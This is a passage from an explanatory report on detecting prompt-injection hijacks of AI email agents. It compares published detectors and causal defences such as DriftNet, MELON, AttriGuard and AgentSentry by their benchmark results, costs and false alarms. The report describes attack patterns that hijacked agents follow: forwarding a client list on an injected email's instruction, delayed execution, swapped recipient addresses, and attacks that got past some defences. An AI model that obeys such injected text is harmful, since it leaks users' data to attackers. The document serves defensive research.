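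Ho and colleagues used 113 million emails from 92 organisations to study attacks in which someone takes over an employee's account and sends phishing links from it. Their detector checks how many people an email goes to, how closely those recipients match any group that an employee wrote to in the previous month, whether the text contains common phishing phrases, and how obscure the linked websites are.

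The detector found 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%) in later emails, including mail from 40 organisations that were not in its training data. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but attacks were so rare that about three in four alerts were still false. The true detection rate may be lower than 87.3%, because some narrowly targeted attacks probably escaped both the detector and the users who reported incidents.

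How obscure the links were and how many recipients there were contributed most to the detector's decisions. In user-reported attacks, 95% of the hijacked accounts emailed at least 25 people, because few recipients fall for a phishing email. An attacker who wants Joan's client list needs only one recipient, so the number of recipients would help little in detecting the attack. Comparing recipients with past correspondence still makes sense, because it depends on whom Joan and her firm deal with.

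Even for people, personal routines were of limited use for detecting hijacked accounts. More than 80% of the attacks took place during the account owner's normal working hours. An earlier system that modelled each employee's timing and writing style raised false alarms on 1% to 10% of emails, a rate Ho and colleagues consider unworkable for a company that sends tens of thousands of emails a day.

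### An agent has no settled habits

Joan's agent starts work when she asks it to, and the same model writes its emails whether or not someone has hijacked it. Time of day and writing style are therefore likely to reveal even less about an agent than about a person. Agents are also not very consistent in the actions they choose. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether agents choose the same tools, in the same order and with the same arguments, when given the same request several times. The tool arguments were 28% less consistent for ambiguous tasks than for structured ones. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Even when agents used the same tools in the same order, the final text matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

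Two harmless runs for Joan could differ considerably, because "Summarise today's mail and draft replies" is a fairly open request and her inbox is different every day. Models also varied in how consistently they chose and ordered their tools, so a record of normal behaviour may become outdated when a vendor replaces the model, even if Joan and her work have not changed.

Joan's contacts and her firm's usual correspondence are a steadier basis for comparison. Ho and colleagues could not see what attackers had searched for inside people's hijacked email accounts, but they suggested unusual searches as a signal for future detectors. The log of Joan's agent does include every search it ran and every file it opened, along with the messages it had read by then. If the system also keeps her request, a detector can check whether the request or the dealer's email better explains why the agent opened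 the client list.

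## How well do detectors that learn from action logs work?

A developer can train a detector on harmless runs alone, so that it flags whatever departs from them. This is anomaly detection in the strict sense. A developer can also train a detector on runs labeled as harmless or hijacked, so that it learns the difference. Both methods have scored above 90% in published tests, but none of those tests used real mail. The highest scores come from synthetic runs with regularities that a detector could learn instead of the signs of a hijack.

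Researchers usually summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that were in fact hijacked) and recall (the share of hijacked runs that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and a detector with low precision or low recall has a low score. The score also depends on the share of test runs that are attacks. If half the runs are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

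### Learning from harmless runs

TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues presented in October 2025, builds a profile of an agent's normal behaviour from its tool calls and their results. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning. Liu and colleagues' examples include the hospital agent from the previous section.

The order of this agent's calls varies, so TraceAegis sorts the agent's tools into levels. Each tool starts at its earliest position in any normal run, and an algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level. TraceAegis then splits every run into short paths that go through the levels in order. A run that involves both departments becomes two paths, which both go from the symptoms through the recommendation, but one ends at orthopaedics and the other at psychiatry.

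Next, a language model writes down the conditions under which each path normally occurs. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain led there in another, the combined rule accepts both.

The structural check splits each new run into paths and flags the run if any path is missing from the normal logs. If the run passes, a language model does the semantic check by comparing the run's details with the rule for each path. The run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the structural check, because the path appears in the normal logs, but fails the semantic check.

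Liu et al. tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they collected 1,300 normal runs and created 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had sequences of calls that never occurred in normal use. The others had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model:

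| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unfamiliar sequences caught | Familiar sequences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.965 | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Purchasing | 93.0% | 93.3% | 0.932 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.93 for the hospital agent and 0.96 for the purchasing agent, but its detailed results give the reverse. The published accuracy figures imply that each test included about 300 normal runs, so the false alarm rate would be roughly 3% for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent.

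The profile helped, since DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.85 and 0.84 when it judged the same runs without one. But the results also depended on the language model. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the F1 for purchasing fell to 0.74, and TraceAegis caught only 64 of the 150 abnormal runs with familiar sequences.

Neither scenario involved email, and the agents in both follow a fairly fixed workflow. Joan Pryce's agent, by contrast, can search, read, open files and send mail in almost any order. If she has ever asked it to answer a client and attach the fee schedule, her normal logs already show it reading mail, reading a file and then sending mail. The theft of the client list follows the same sequence, so it would probably pass the structural check. The semantic check would then need a rule about which files may go to whom, and why. A hospital has a limited number of departments, each with typical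 symptoms, but nobody could write a similarly short list of good reasons to email a file. TraceAegis also does not use the user's request, so it could not check whether Joan had asked her agent to send anything.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal red team (staff who test their employer's systems by attacking them) targeted a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with a disturbed sequence, a recall of 94.3%, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy. They give no false alarm rate for the trial. This agent also had a fixed five-stage workflow, so a premature report was easy to recognise.

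*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a detector that takes the user's request into account. Advani trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs. One part learns which requests and sequences of actions belong together. Another part compresses a sequence into a short summary and tries to reconstruct the sequence from it, which works well for normal runs and badly for strange ones. The detector's F1 score was 0.88 on one set of runs and 0.94 on another. A check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for a language-model judge, so the detector is probably fast enough to use while an agent is working.

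General-purpose methods for finding outliers did much worse on the same runs. The best scored 0.69. The other two scored 0.55 and 0.53, which is worse than the score of about 0.63 from flagging every run. Advani explains that these methods averaged all the steps of a run, so one bad step was hard to see among the good ones. Stealing a client list may also involve only one or two bad steps.

Advani created abnormal runs by having GPT-5 insert up to three wrong steps into each normal run, such as closing the music app halfway through a task about new releases. An attacker who sends an email has good reason to choose actions that fit the agent's work better than these. Advani also used anomalies of this kind to set the alarm threshold, so the detector did not learn from harmless runs alone.

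Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval, a public security benchmark for agents. But Advani included no harmless runs from that benchmark, and a detector that flagged every run would have caught all the attacks. Trajectory Guard was also less accurate on longer runs, with an F1 of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for eleven or more. Joan's quiet morning took six tool calls, so a busy one could easily exceed eleven.

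### Learning from labelled hijacks

Training a detector on hijacked runs requires many labelled examples. Pinjari and Saint-Germain created AgentDrift, described in the previous section, for this purpose in September 2026. It contains 12,536 labelled runs by five kinds of agent. About 44% of the runs are hijacked and 32% are ordinary harmless runs. The rest are 1,500 runs in which the agent resisted an attack and 1,500 harmless runs with alarming content.

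The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B generate each full run in this data as a single response, including the tool calls, their results and the labels, so no agent was actually hijacked. A program rejected any run that broke the format, for example by using a tool that the agent did not have. The researchers then read 1,200 runs and found that 99.6% had correct labels throughout.

In an initial review of the runs, Llama rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless ones with alarming content. It misclassified legitimate requests as attacks, even though it had generated those requests itself. This was one model with one set of review instructions, but the result is a good reason to test a language-model judge on harmless runs before relying on its alarms.

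The researchers' detector, DriftNet, uses an existing text model to convert each step's tool name, arguments and result, along with the agent's stated reasoning, into 768 numbers that represent their meaning. DriftNet adds the four features for outside addresses described in the previous section. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) then processes all the steps together, so it can connect an action at step 5 with an email the agent opened at step 3. DriftNet has fewer than two million trainable parameters, while StepGuard, a comparable detector that judges individual actions, has four billion.

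DriftNet estimates the probability that the agent was hijacked during the run and labels each step as harmless, injection point, hijacked or resisted injection. Joan could use the step labels to find which email caused the problem and which actions she might need to undo. *AgentTracer* (2026) treats searching the logs for the source as a separate investigation, which begins after someone has found an anomalous tool call.

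Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared DriftNet with a deliberately simple baseline that uses six features of a run:

- the number of steps
- the number of outside recipients
- whether there is any outside recipient
- whether there is any outside web address
- the number of calls to tools that send, delete or execute something
- the number of suspicious terms in the text

The baseline combines these with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The researchers trained both detectors on the same runs and tested them on 1,722 other runs, none of which shared a task with the training data. The table shows the share of runs that each detector flagged. This share is the recall for hijacked runs and the false alarm rate for the other types.

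| Type of run | Runs in the test | Six-feature baseline | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, all patterns | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Hijacked, every later step serves the attacker | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Hijacked for one or two steps, then recovery | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Hijacked, delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary harmless | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
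| Harmless, with alarming content | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The baseline works well only when the agent keeps obeying the attacker for the rest of the run. It missed more than four in five hijacks that lasted one or two steps. It also flagged runs where the agent resisted an attack almost twice as often as ordinary harmless runs, because the attacker's text was still in the log.

For email agents alone, DriftNet's recall was 98.7% and its false alarm rate was 0.5%. The test included 343 email runs, so DriftNet missed two hijacks and raised one false alarm.

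Across all five kinds of agent, DriftNet missed 12 hijacks, eight of which used delayed execution. In 11 of the 12, the agent's actions involved no outside address. For example, it moved an email to a folder or froze a bank card. The researchers found that in nine cases the supposed injection contained no readable instruction, so these misses are partly due to faulty data.

DriftNet's mistakes were usually made with high confidence. It assigned a hijack probability below 12% to 11 of the 12 hijacks it missed, and above 99% to 12 of its 14 false alarms. Joan would therefore miss most of its mistakes if she reviewed only the cases it marked as uncertain.

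### Shortcuts in the synthetic data

These scores would mean much less if DriftNet had learned quirks of the model that generated the data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested one such shortcut. For each test run, they looked up its invented user and contacts in the training data and predicted the type of run in which those people most often appeared. This lookup ignored the agent's behaviour, but it correctly classified 86.1% of runs as hijacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not hijacked".

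The shortcut exists because the researchers started several generation jobs at once and many of the jobs produced their own set of fictional people, so most of these people appear in only one type of run. DriftNet's text input includes names, companies and addresses, so it could have learned the same associations between people and run types.

The exception is email, where all the jobs drew on a shared pool of 47 invented users and the lookup was right only 47.7% of the time, worse than always giving the same answer. DriftNet did slightly better on email than on the whole test, so identities are unlikely to explain its email result.

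Pinjari and Saint-Germain give three more arguments in DriftNet's defence. Its four address features record only whether an address is outside the user's circle, not whose it is. An identity stays the same throughout a run, so it can't reveal which step was hijacked. DriftNet's false alarm rates on resisted attacks and on harmless runs that look alarming are also lower than the lookup's accuracy would allow. The researchers still advise reading the run-level scores alongside the lookup result. They recommend repeating the test with placeholders instead of names, or with people absent from the training data, but leave both for future work.

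The argument about steps rules out identities as a shortcut, but not others, such as a step's position. DriftNet's input includes each step's position, and the injected instruction arrives at step 2 or step 3 in about 98% of the hijacked runs. DriftNet identified the right step in 98.7% of hijacked runs, but this is less impressive because there are usually only two likely candidates.

The agent's stated reasoning may be a more serious problem. The researchers told Llama that an agent that resisted an attack must give a specific reason in two or three sentences, one that obeyed must sound convinced, and one that recovered must name what had gone wrong. DriftNet takes this reasoning as input, so its perfect result on resisted attacks may show only that it can recognise a written refusal, without checking whether any harmful action followed. A real agent may not explain itself so clearly, and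 an ordinary action log contains only the tool calls, their arguments and their results. The researchers report no test with the reasoning removed.

Llama wrote both the harmless and the hijacked runs, and the researchers argue that its general style therefore cannot distinguish them. This is only partly reassuring, because Llama was given different instructions and a different worked example for each type of run. As a result, 75.3% of the harmless runs with alarming content mention a sum of $5,000, and a detector could learn to treat that sum as a sign that a run is harmless.

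The mix of runs also makes the test easier than a real mailbox. DriftNet's precision was 98.2% in a test where 45% of the runs were hijacked, and it would be lower where hijacks are rare, as a later section explains. The test contained few cases like the freelance bookkeeper's, because the harmless runs with alarming content seldom involved an outside recipient. The researchers plan to add more such cases.

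### Does the order of the steps matter?

Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute DriftNet's advantage over the baseline to the fact that it reads the steps in order. But DriftNet also uses the full text of every step, while the baseline has only a count of suspicious terms. To separate the two effects, they would have to test a detector that uses the same text but ignores the order.

Zavrak (2026) made a similar comparison in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, using 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked runs from RAS-Eval. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neural networks that used the connections between tool calls reached at most 0.917. A standard method based on decision trees reached 0.975 using the pooled text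 of the calls but not their order. So the text contained most of the evidence in these runs. The same could be true of DriftNet, though the two datasets are quite different.

Zavrak also measured how much better a detector performs when its training and test runs share tasks. The table gives the AUROC of one of the neural networks.

| What the detector uses | Shared tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
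| Tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Without the text, the network had mostly learned which tools belong to which task. This is a reason to distrust results from tests that split their runs at random. Pinjari and Saint-Germain avoided the problem by keeping the tasks separate. The result also suggests that a mail provider that logged only tool names and message sizes to protect its users' privacy could not expect good detection.

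A detector that uses the text can still miss a small change. One of Zavrak's networks caught 87% of the attacks that altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls, but 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered only the arguments. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the numbers that represent the text, and the same may be true of replacing a recipient's address. DriftNet's address features should help detect a replaced address.

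Even the high scores on RAS-Eval may be too favourable. The harmless runs came from eight language models, but all the attacked runs came from one. Zavrak acknowledges that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing.

Results were much weaker on ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 curated runs with more than 2,000 different tools. Zavrak's best detector had an AUROC of 0.784, catching 61% of the unsafe runs and raising false alarms on 21% of the safe ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that even frontier large language models reach an F1 of only 0.767 when judging ATBench runs. Several things could explain Zavrak's lower scores. ATBench includes several kinds of attack besides prompt injection, its runs are short, and Zavrak had far fewer examples to train on. Even so, the scores are a reason not to expect 98% recall from a detector that encounters unfamiliar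 tools and attacks.

DriftNet has not been tested on such a change. Pinjari and Saint-Germain write that their results establish nothing about runs from other models or from real agents, and they call a test on logs of real agent traffic "decisive".

They and Zavrak also tested their detectors only on completed runs. A detector used that way on Joan's agent could identify the theft only after the client list had gone out at step 8. The researchers suggest that DriftNet could score a run repeatedly as it grows, without a change to its design. Its accuracy might suffer, however, because it currently uses later steps to interpret earlier ones, and there are no later steps yet when the agent is about to send the client list.

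## Can a test show that an email, not the user, caused an action?

Detectors that learn from action logs can check whether a run looks like earlier ones, but not whether Joan Pryce wanted a particular action. Suppose she asks her agent to send the client list to the firm's new insurer. An anomaly detector could easily flag this action, even though Joan authorised it, because the agent has never written to the insurer or sent the list to anyone. If an injected instruction then makes the agent quote Greta Sommer a fee that is far too low, the detector could easily miss it, because the agent routinely answers Greta about fees, though Joan did not authorise that price.

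*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in which the agent's tool calls showed no sign of the attack. A user asked the agent to compare hotels in Paris and London, and some of the hotel reviews contained an instruction to recommend a different hotel. The agent looked up the right prices and ratings, calculated the costs, and put the attacker's recommendation at the top of its answer.

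In a causal test, the program around the agent runs the model again with part of its input changed, to see whether the agent would still take the same action. The test doesn't depend on how rare the action is and needs no record of Joan's habits or contacts, so it could work on the agent's first day. But it requires the model's full input, which an ordinary action log doesn't contain, and the program has to hold back each tool call until the test is finished.

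### MELON: take away the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. If the request disappears and the agent still proposes the same tool call, something in the content must have asked for it. MELON tests this at every step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, and the program holds them back.
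2. The program runs the model again without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. It keeps everything the tools have returned, and adds a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It saves any tool calls from this masked run in a list, without executing them.
4. It compares the agent's proposed calls with every call on the list. A text model converts a description of each call into numbers that represent its meaning, and two calls match if their similarity exceeds 0.8. For outgoing mail, MELON compares the recipients and ignores the message body.
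5. If any pair matches, MELON stops the run.

Suppose Joan types, "Answer Greta's question about the fee, and send the reply." While looking for Greta's message, the agent also opens one from the equipment dealer, which contains an instruction to forward the client list. In the masked run, the model receives both emails and the fee schedule, but not Joan's request. It summarises them and, following the dealer's instruction, proposes a call to open the client list. The test adds that call to its list of calls from the masked run.

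In the original run, the agent first proposes a reply to Greta. Nothing on the saved list resembles it, so MELON allows it. The agent then proposes to open the client list, which matches an entry on the saved list, and MELON stops the run before the agent reads the file. The saved list is necessary here because the masked run reached the injected task one step earlier than the original run.

A tool call in the masked run is not enough for MELON to raise an alarm, because the agent may have ignored the injected instruction in the original run. Stopping that run would then leave the user's task unfinished for no benefit.

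This design probably has a weakness with email. If Greta had written "Please reply by noon", the masked run might also have proposed a reply to her, since its neutral request is to carry out instructions. The recipients in the two runs would then match, and MELON would stop a reply that Joan had explicitly requested.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to write something to the user, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 10, the agent in the original run used data it already had, while the agent in the masked run proposed to fetch the data again. This could well happen in an inbox, where an agent has often read the messages an attacker wants before it opens the malicious one.

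The word "provable" in the paper's subtitle refers to a version with n different neutral requests, whose average similarity score decides whether to raise an alarm. If harmless runs have an expected score μ below the threshold θ, then

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.0003. The paper's figure is slightly lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The bound assumes that the n results are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same emails each time. Reaching it would also take 100 extra model runs per step, but the main tests used one.

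### AttriGuard: weaken the email

AttriGuard, from March 2026, does the opposite. It keeps the user's request and reduces the power of outside content to give orders. He and colleagues define the control effect of that content on a tool call c as

CE(c) = log p(c | original content) − log p(c | weakened content)

where p is the probability that the agent proposes the call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joan's agent forwards the client list with a probability of 90% after reading the dealer's email and 1% after reading a weakened version. The control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. For the reply to Greta, the probabilities might be 95% and 90%, which gives about 0.05. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model once more and checks whether the call survives.

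A second language model first rewrites the tools' output. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and changes text addressed to the reader into a description. For instance, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send one. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons in the text for taking an action. The facts are supposed to remain, so that the agent can still find an address or a price.

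The agent's model then chooses its next step again from the user's request, its past actions and the rewritten content. AttriGuard reuses the exact past actions because two independent runs would diverge for harmless reasons. It allows a proposed tool call if the re-run calls the same tool with the same arguments. If only the tool matches, a language-model judge decides whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks calls that fail the test, tells the agent to concentrate on the user's request, and lets the run continue.

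He and colleagues also tried having the agent always work from the rewritten content, which would make the comparison unnecessary. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 54% of its tasks under attack, compared with 67% for AttriGuard, because rewriting can remove details that tool calls need.

### AgentSentry: test again as the run develops

AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues, runs its checks each time a tool returns something. (It is a different system from Agent-Sentry, which records the source of each argument.) It replaces the user's request with a probe, a fixed question about whether the returned content is trying to control the agent. If so, the model must quote the passage and name the action it would lead to. AgentSentry then cuts the quoted passage from the content. Pairing the original request and the probe with the original and cut content gives four combinations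 to compare. None of the re-runs executes a tool call.

The most important comparison keeps the user's request but removes the passage. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the action depended on that passage. AgentSentry's basic alarm also requires that the action the agent names in response to the probe disappear.

In one test, a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the sent copy. The user had only asked for help with a lunch appointment. The probe found the instruction immediately, but AgentSentry allowed the agent's next two actions, a contact lookup and a new calendar event, because the agent still chose them when the instruction was removed. The agent then proposed to read the unread email, which it did not do without the instruction. AgentSentry raised an alarm, removed the instruction and had the agent choose again,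 and the agent finished the appointment task without opening the email.

An instruction can also take effect gradually or after a delay. AgentSentry therefore checks for a trend over three consecutive tool returns and records recent attempts to trigger actions through injected text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 96 longer attacks. Half were meant to make the agent write to the right person but include private data that the task did not need. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded against the full system, and 43 succeeded without the trend check. Of all 96 attacks, 11 succeeded against the full system. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless runs.

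### Results on a shared benchmark

All three teams used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated agents for office work (including email), Slack, banking and travel. The table gives the results from each method's own paper, averaged over several kinds of attack, first without and then with the defence. A task counts as completed under attack only if the agent also does not carry out the attacker's goal.

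| Method and model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| MELON, o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 46.5% → 36.3% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 54.7% → 46.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 42.7% → 52.3% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
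| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 47.7% → 48.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 78.4% → 76.3% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% → 0% | 40.2% → 71.7% | 72.2% → 75.3% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 85.6% → 80.4% |

In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard also reduced attack success to about zero on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. MELON leaves tasks unfinished because it ends the run at the first alarm, whereas the other two methods let the agent continue. In one set of office tasks, the share completed under attack fell from 92% to 55% when Zhang and colleagues made AgentSentry stop at an alarm.

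The three methods' rows are not directly comparable. Attacks on Llama without a defence succeeded 28.5% of the time in one paper and 15.5% in another, because the papers used different attacks and versions of the benchmark. The models are also old, and the attacks follow fixed templates. The email contest described earlier showed that such attacks are easier to resist than messages written by people. With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4% even for attacks of the same kind.

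MELON and AttriGuard did worse when competing researchers tested them. In tests by He and colleagues, 10.5% of attacks succeeded against MELON on Llama, compared with 1.3% in MELON's own paper. Zhang and colleagues found that between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, depending on the model, and that it intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. They also measured a false alarm rate of 24% for MELON on GPT-4o, compared with the 9% Zhu and colleagues reported. Researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's system, so the true rates may lie between the original results and the competitors' results. No independent group appears to have tested AgentSentry yet.

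### The cost of re-running an agent

Every check requires at least one more call to a language model. Zhu and colleagues estimate that MELON roughly doubles the cost of using a commercial model, though the two runs can take place at the same time. He and colleagues measured the average time per task under one kind of attack:

| Model | No defence | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 s | 16.6 s | 32.4 s |
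| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2 s | 29.5 s | 41.2 s |

AttriGuard also doubled the amount of text that Llama had to process. AgentSentry increased the average time for a harmless task on Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds, the number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0, and the number of tokens by a factor of 2.5. Joan would hardly notice an extra 20 seconds while her agent summarises the morning's mail, but a provider with millions of users would pay twice as much, with nearly all of the extra money spent on checking runs in which nothing was wrong.

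Testing only the actions that can do harm saves money. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes one piece of context at a time, and only when the agent is about to take a privileged action, such as sending mail. If an outside document supports the action more strongly than the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that document. On Joan's uneventful morning, the agent sent nothing, so there would have been little or nothing to test. But Zhang and colleagues found that CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks and still let about 12% of attacks succeed.

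### When the email has a legitimate influence

Many false alarms may occur because an email can influence an action for good reasons, and a test of influence will detect that too. Suppose Joan says, "Send September's receipts to Maria, the bookkeeper. Her address is in Dilip's email." Joan has chosen the action and the recipient, but the agent can't send the receipts without the address in the email.

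To isolate this effect, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 pairs of cases. The user authorised the same action in both cases of a pair, such as a bank transfer to Alice, but supplied the account number in only one. In the other, the agent had to look it up with a legitimate tool. The researchers rebuilt CausalArmor's measure from its published description and calculated it with two models, Llama and Gemma. With both models, the case that required a lookup looked more like an attack on this measure in all 24 pairs.

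They also compared each authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised actions looked more suspicious on average, so the measure provides some evidence. But changing the source of the account number changed the score more, on average, than changing the recipient. With the threshold set to avoid all false alarms, the measure caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

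AttriGuard is designed to allow facts from outside content, but it also had trouble with these cases. It blocked 113 of 240 authorised calls and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge rejected a larger share of the unauthorised calls it checked, but it checked fewer of them, because they more often matched the re-run exactly and passed automatically. The researchers built these cases to be difficult and supplied the actions themselves.

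AttriGuard did better in Ahad and colleagues' live test of 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. But in all nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action, the user did not get the intended result. They also found that a block could cause the version they tested to skip its next check, so 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked.

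An attacker can also exploit the agent's legitimate reliance on outside facts. If someone has replaced Maria's address in Dilip's email, the agent will send the receipts to the wrong person without following any injected instruction, so AgentSentry has no instruction to remove. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, 2 also got past AgentSentry, and both stated a false recipient as fact.

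### "Do what Maria asks in her email"

Now suppose Maria writes to Joan asking for the receipts, and Joan tells her agent, "Do what Maria asks in her email." The email now determines the whole action, with Joan's permission. The table shows how the three methods would probably treat this request and the two earlier actions, judging from their designs, since nobody has tested them on these cases.

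| Action | MELON | AttriGuard | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply to Greta that Joan requested | Allows it, unless Greta's email also asks for a reply | Allows it | Allows it |
| The forward that the dealer's email requested | Stops the run | Blocks the call | Removes the instruction and continues |
| The receipts that Maria requested, on Joan's orders | Stops the run | Allows it | Depends on the probe's verdict on Maria's email |

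MELON's masked run would carry out Maria's request without needing Joan's, so its calls would match those of the normal run and raise a false alarm. All nine of MELON's false alarms on GPT-4o came from requests like Joan's, such as to complete every task on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reveal real security risks, because the user is letting the agent follow instructions in unverified text. Their argument is reasonable for a web page that anyone can edit, but Joan knows Maria and has asked for something that people ask their assistants to do every day.

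AttriGuard would keep Joan's request, so a sentence reporting that Maria wants the receipts should be enough for the call to survive. The call would also survive if an attacker had written the email from Maria's account. AttriGuard is not designed to stop attacks on requests that hand over the whole decision. For this or a related reason, He and colleagues removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their test. They say causal attribution gives the right answer in such cases but cannot verify that the content is genuine.

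They do try to protect narrower permissions. If the user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of them gets the email, but it may not make the agent write to Carol. But when He and colleagues optimised attacks against AttriGuard, every successful attack had a goal that could pass for a helpful step in the user's task, namely visiting a website for more information.

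For AgentSentry, the result depends on whether the probe treats Maria's sentence as an attempt to control the agent. If it does, AgentSentry removes the sentence, and the agent loses Maria's request. The benchmark results suggest that AgentSentry doesn't always remove such requests. It intervened in only 2 of 97 harmless tasks on GPT-4o, so if these are the same 97 tasks that MELON faced, it did not intervene in at least seven of the nine where MELON raised a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate results for delegated requests, and they acknowledge that AgentSentry can remove instructions that a harmless task needs.

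None of these methods shows how much Joan permitted. If Maria's email asked for the client list as well as the receipts, Joan's words would literally cover both. A bookkeeper needs receipts and has no obvious use for every client's phone number, but running the model again does not reveal what Maria's job entitles her to. The agent would need a record of what Maria may ask for, or have to check with Joan.

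## Why might a good detector fail in a real inbox?

Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured DriftNet's recall of 98.5% and false alarm rate of 1.5% (8 of 525 ordinary harmless runs) in a test where 45% of the runs were hijacked. The share of hijacked runs in Joan Pryce's inbox is probably much lower, since she would likely notice such frequent attacks without a detector.

### When hijacks are rare, most alarms are false

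The base rate is the share of all runs that are hijacked, before anyone applies a detector. Nobody knows this rate for email agents. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000. Out of 10,000 runs, one is hijacked, and DriftNet would almost certainly catch it. It would also flag 1.5% of the other 9,999 runs, which is about 152 false alarms. Precision follows from three numbers:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

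Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. With DriftNet's rates, about 0.6% of alarms are true, or roughly one in 156.

Even if DriftNet caught every hijack, its precision would stay below 0.7%, because nearly all its alarms come from harmless runs. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about as low as the base rate, near 1 in 10,000, and DriftNet's is about 150 times that.

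The same arithmetic applies to the three signals in Joan's hijacked run, which together had a likelihood ratio of 240 (an invented figure). At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds of a hijack before any signal are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 240 gives odds of 240 to 9,999, which is a 2.3% chance of a hijack. The table shows how both results change with the base rate.

| Base rate | True alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms in 10,000 runs | DriftNet's precision | Chance of a hijack after all three signals |
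|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 151 | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 152 | 6% | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 152 | 0.6% | 2.3% |

At 1 in 100, the alarms are well worth investigating. A firm might face this rate for a few days if someone targeted it with a stream of malicious emails. The detector is the same in every row, so a security team that knows only its recall and false alarm rate can't tell how useful the alarms will be.

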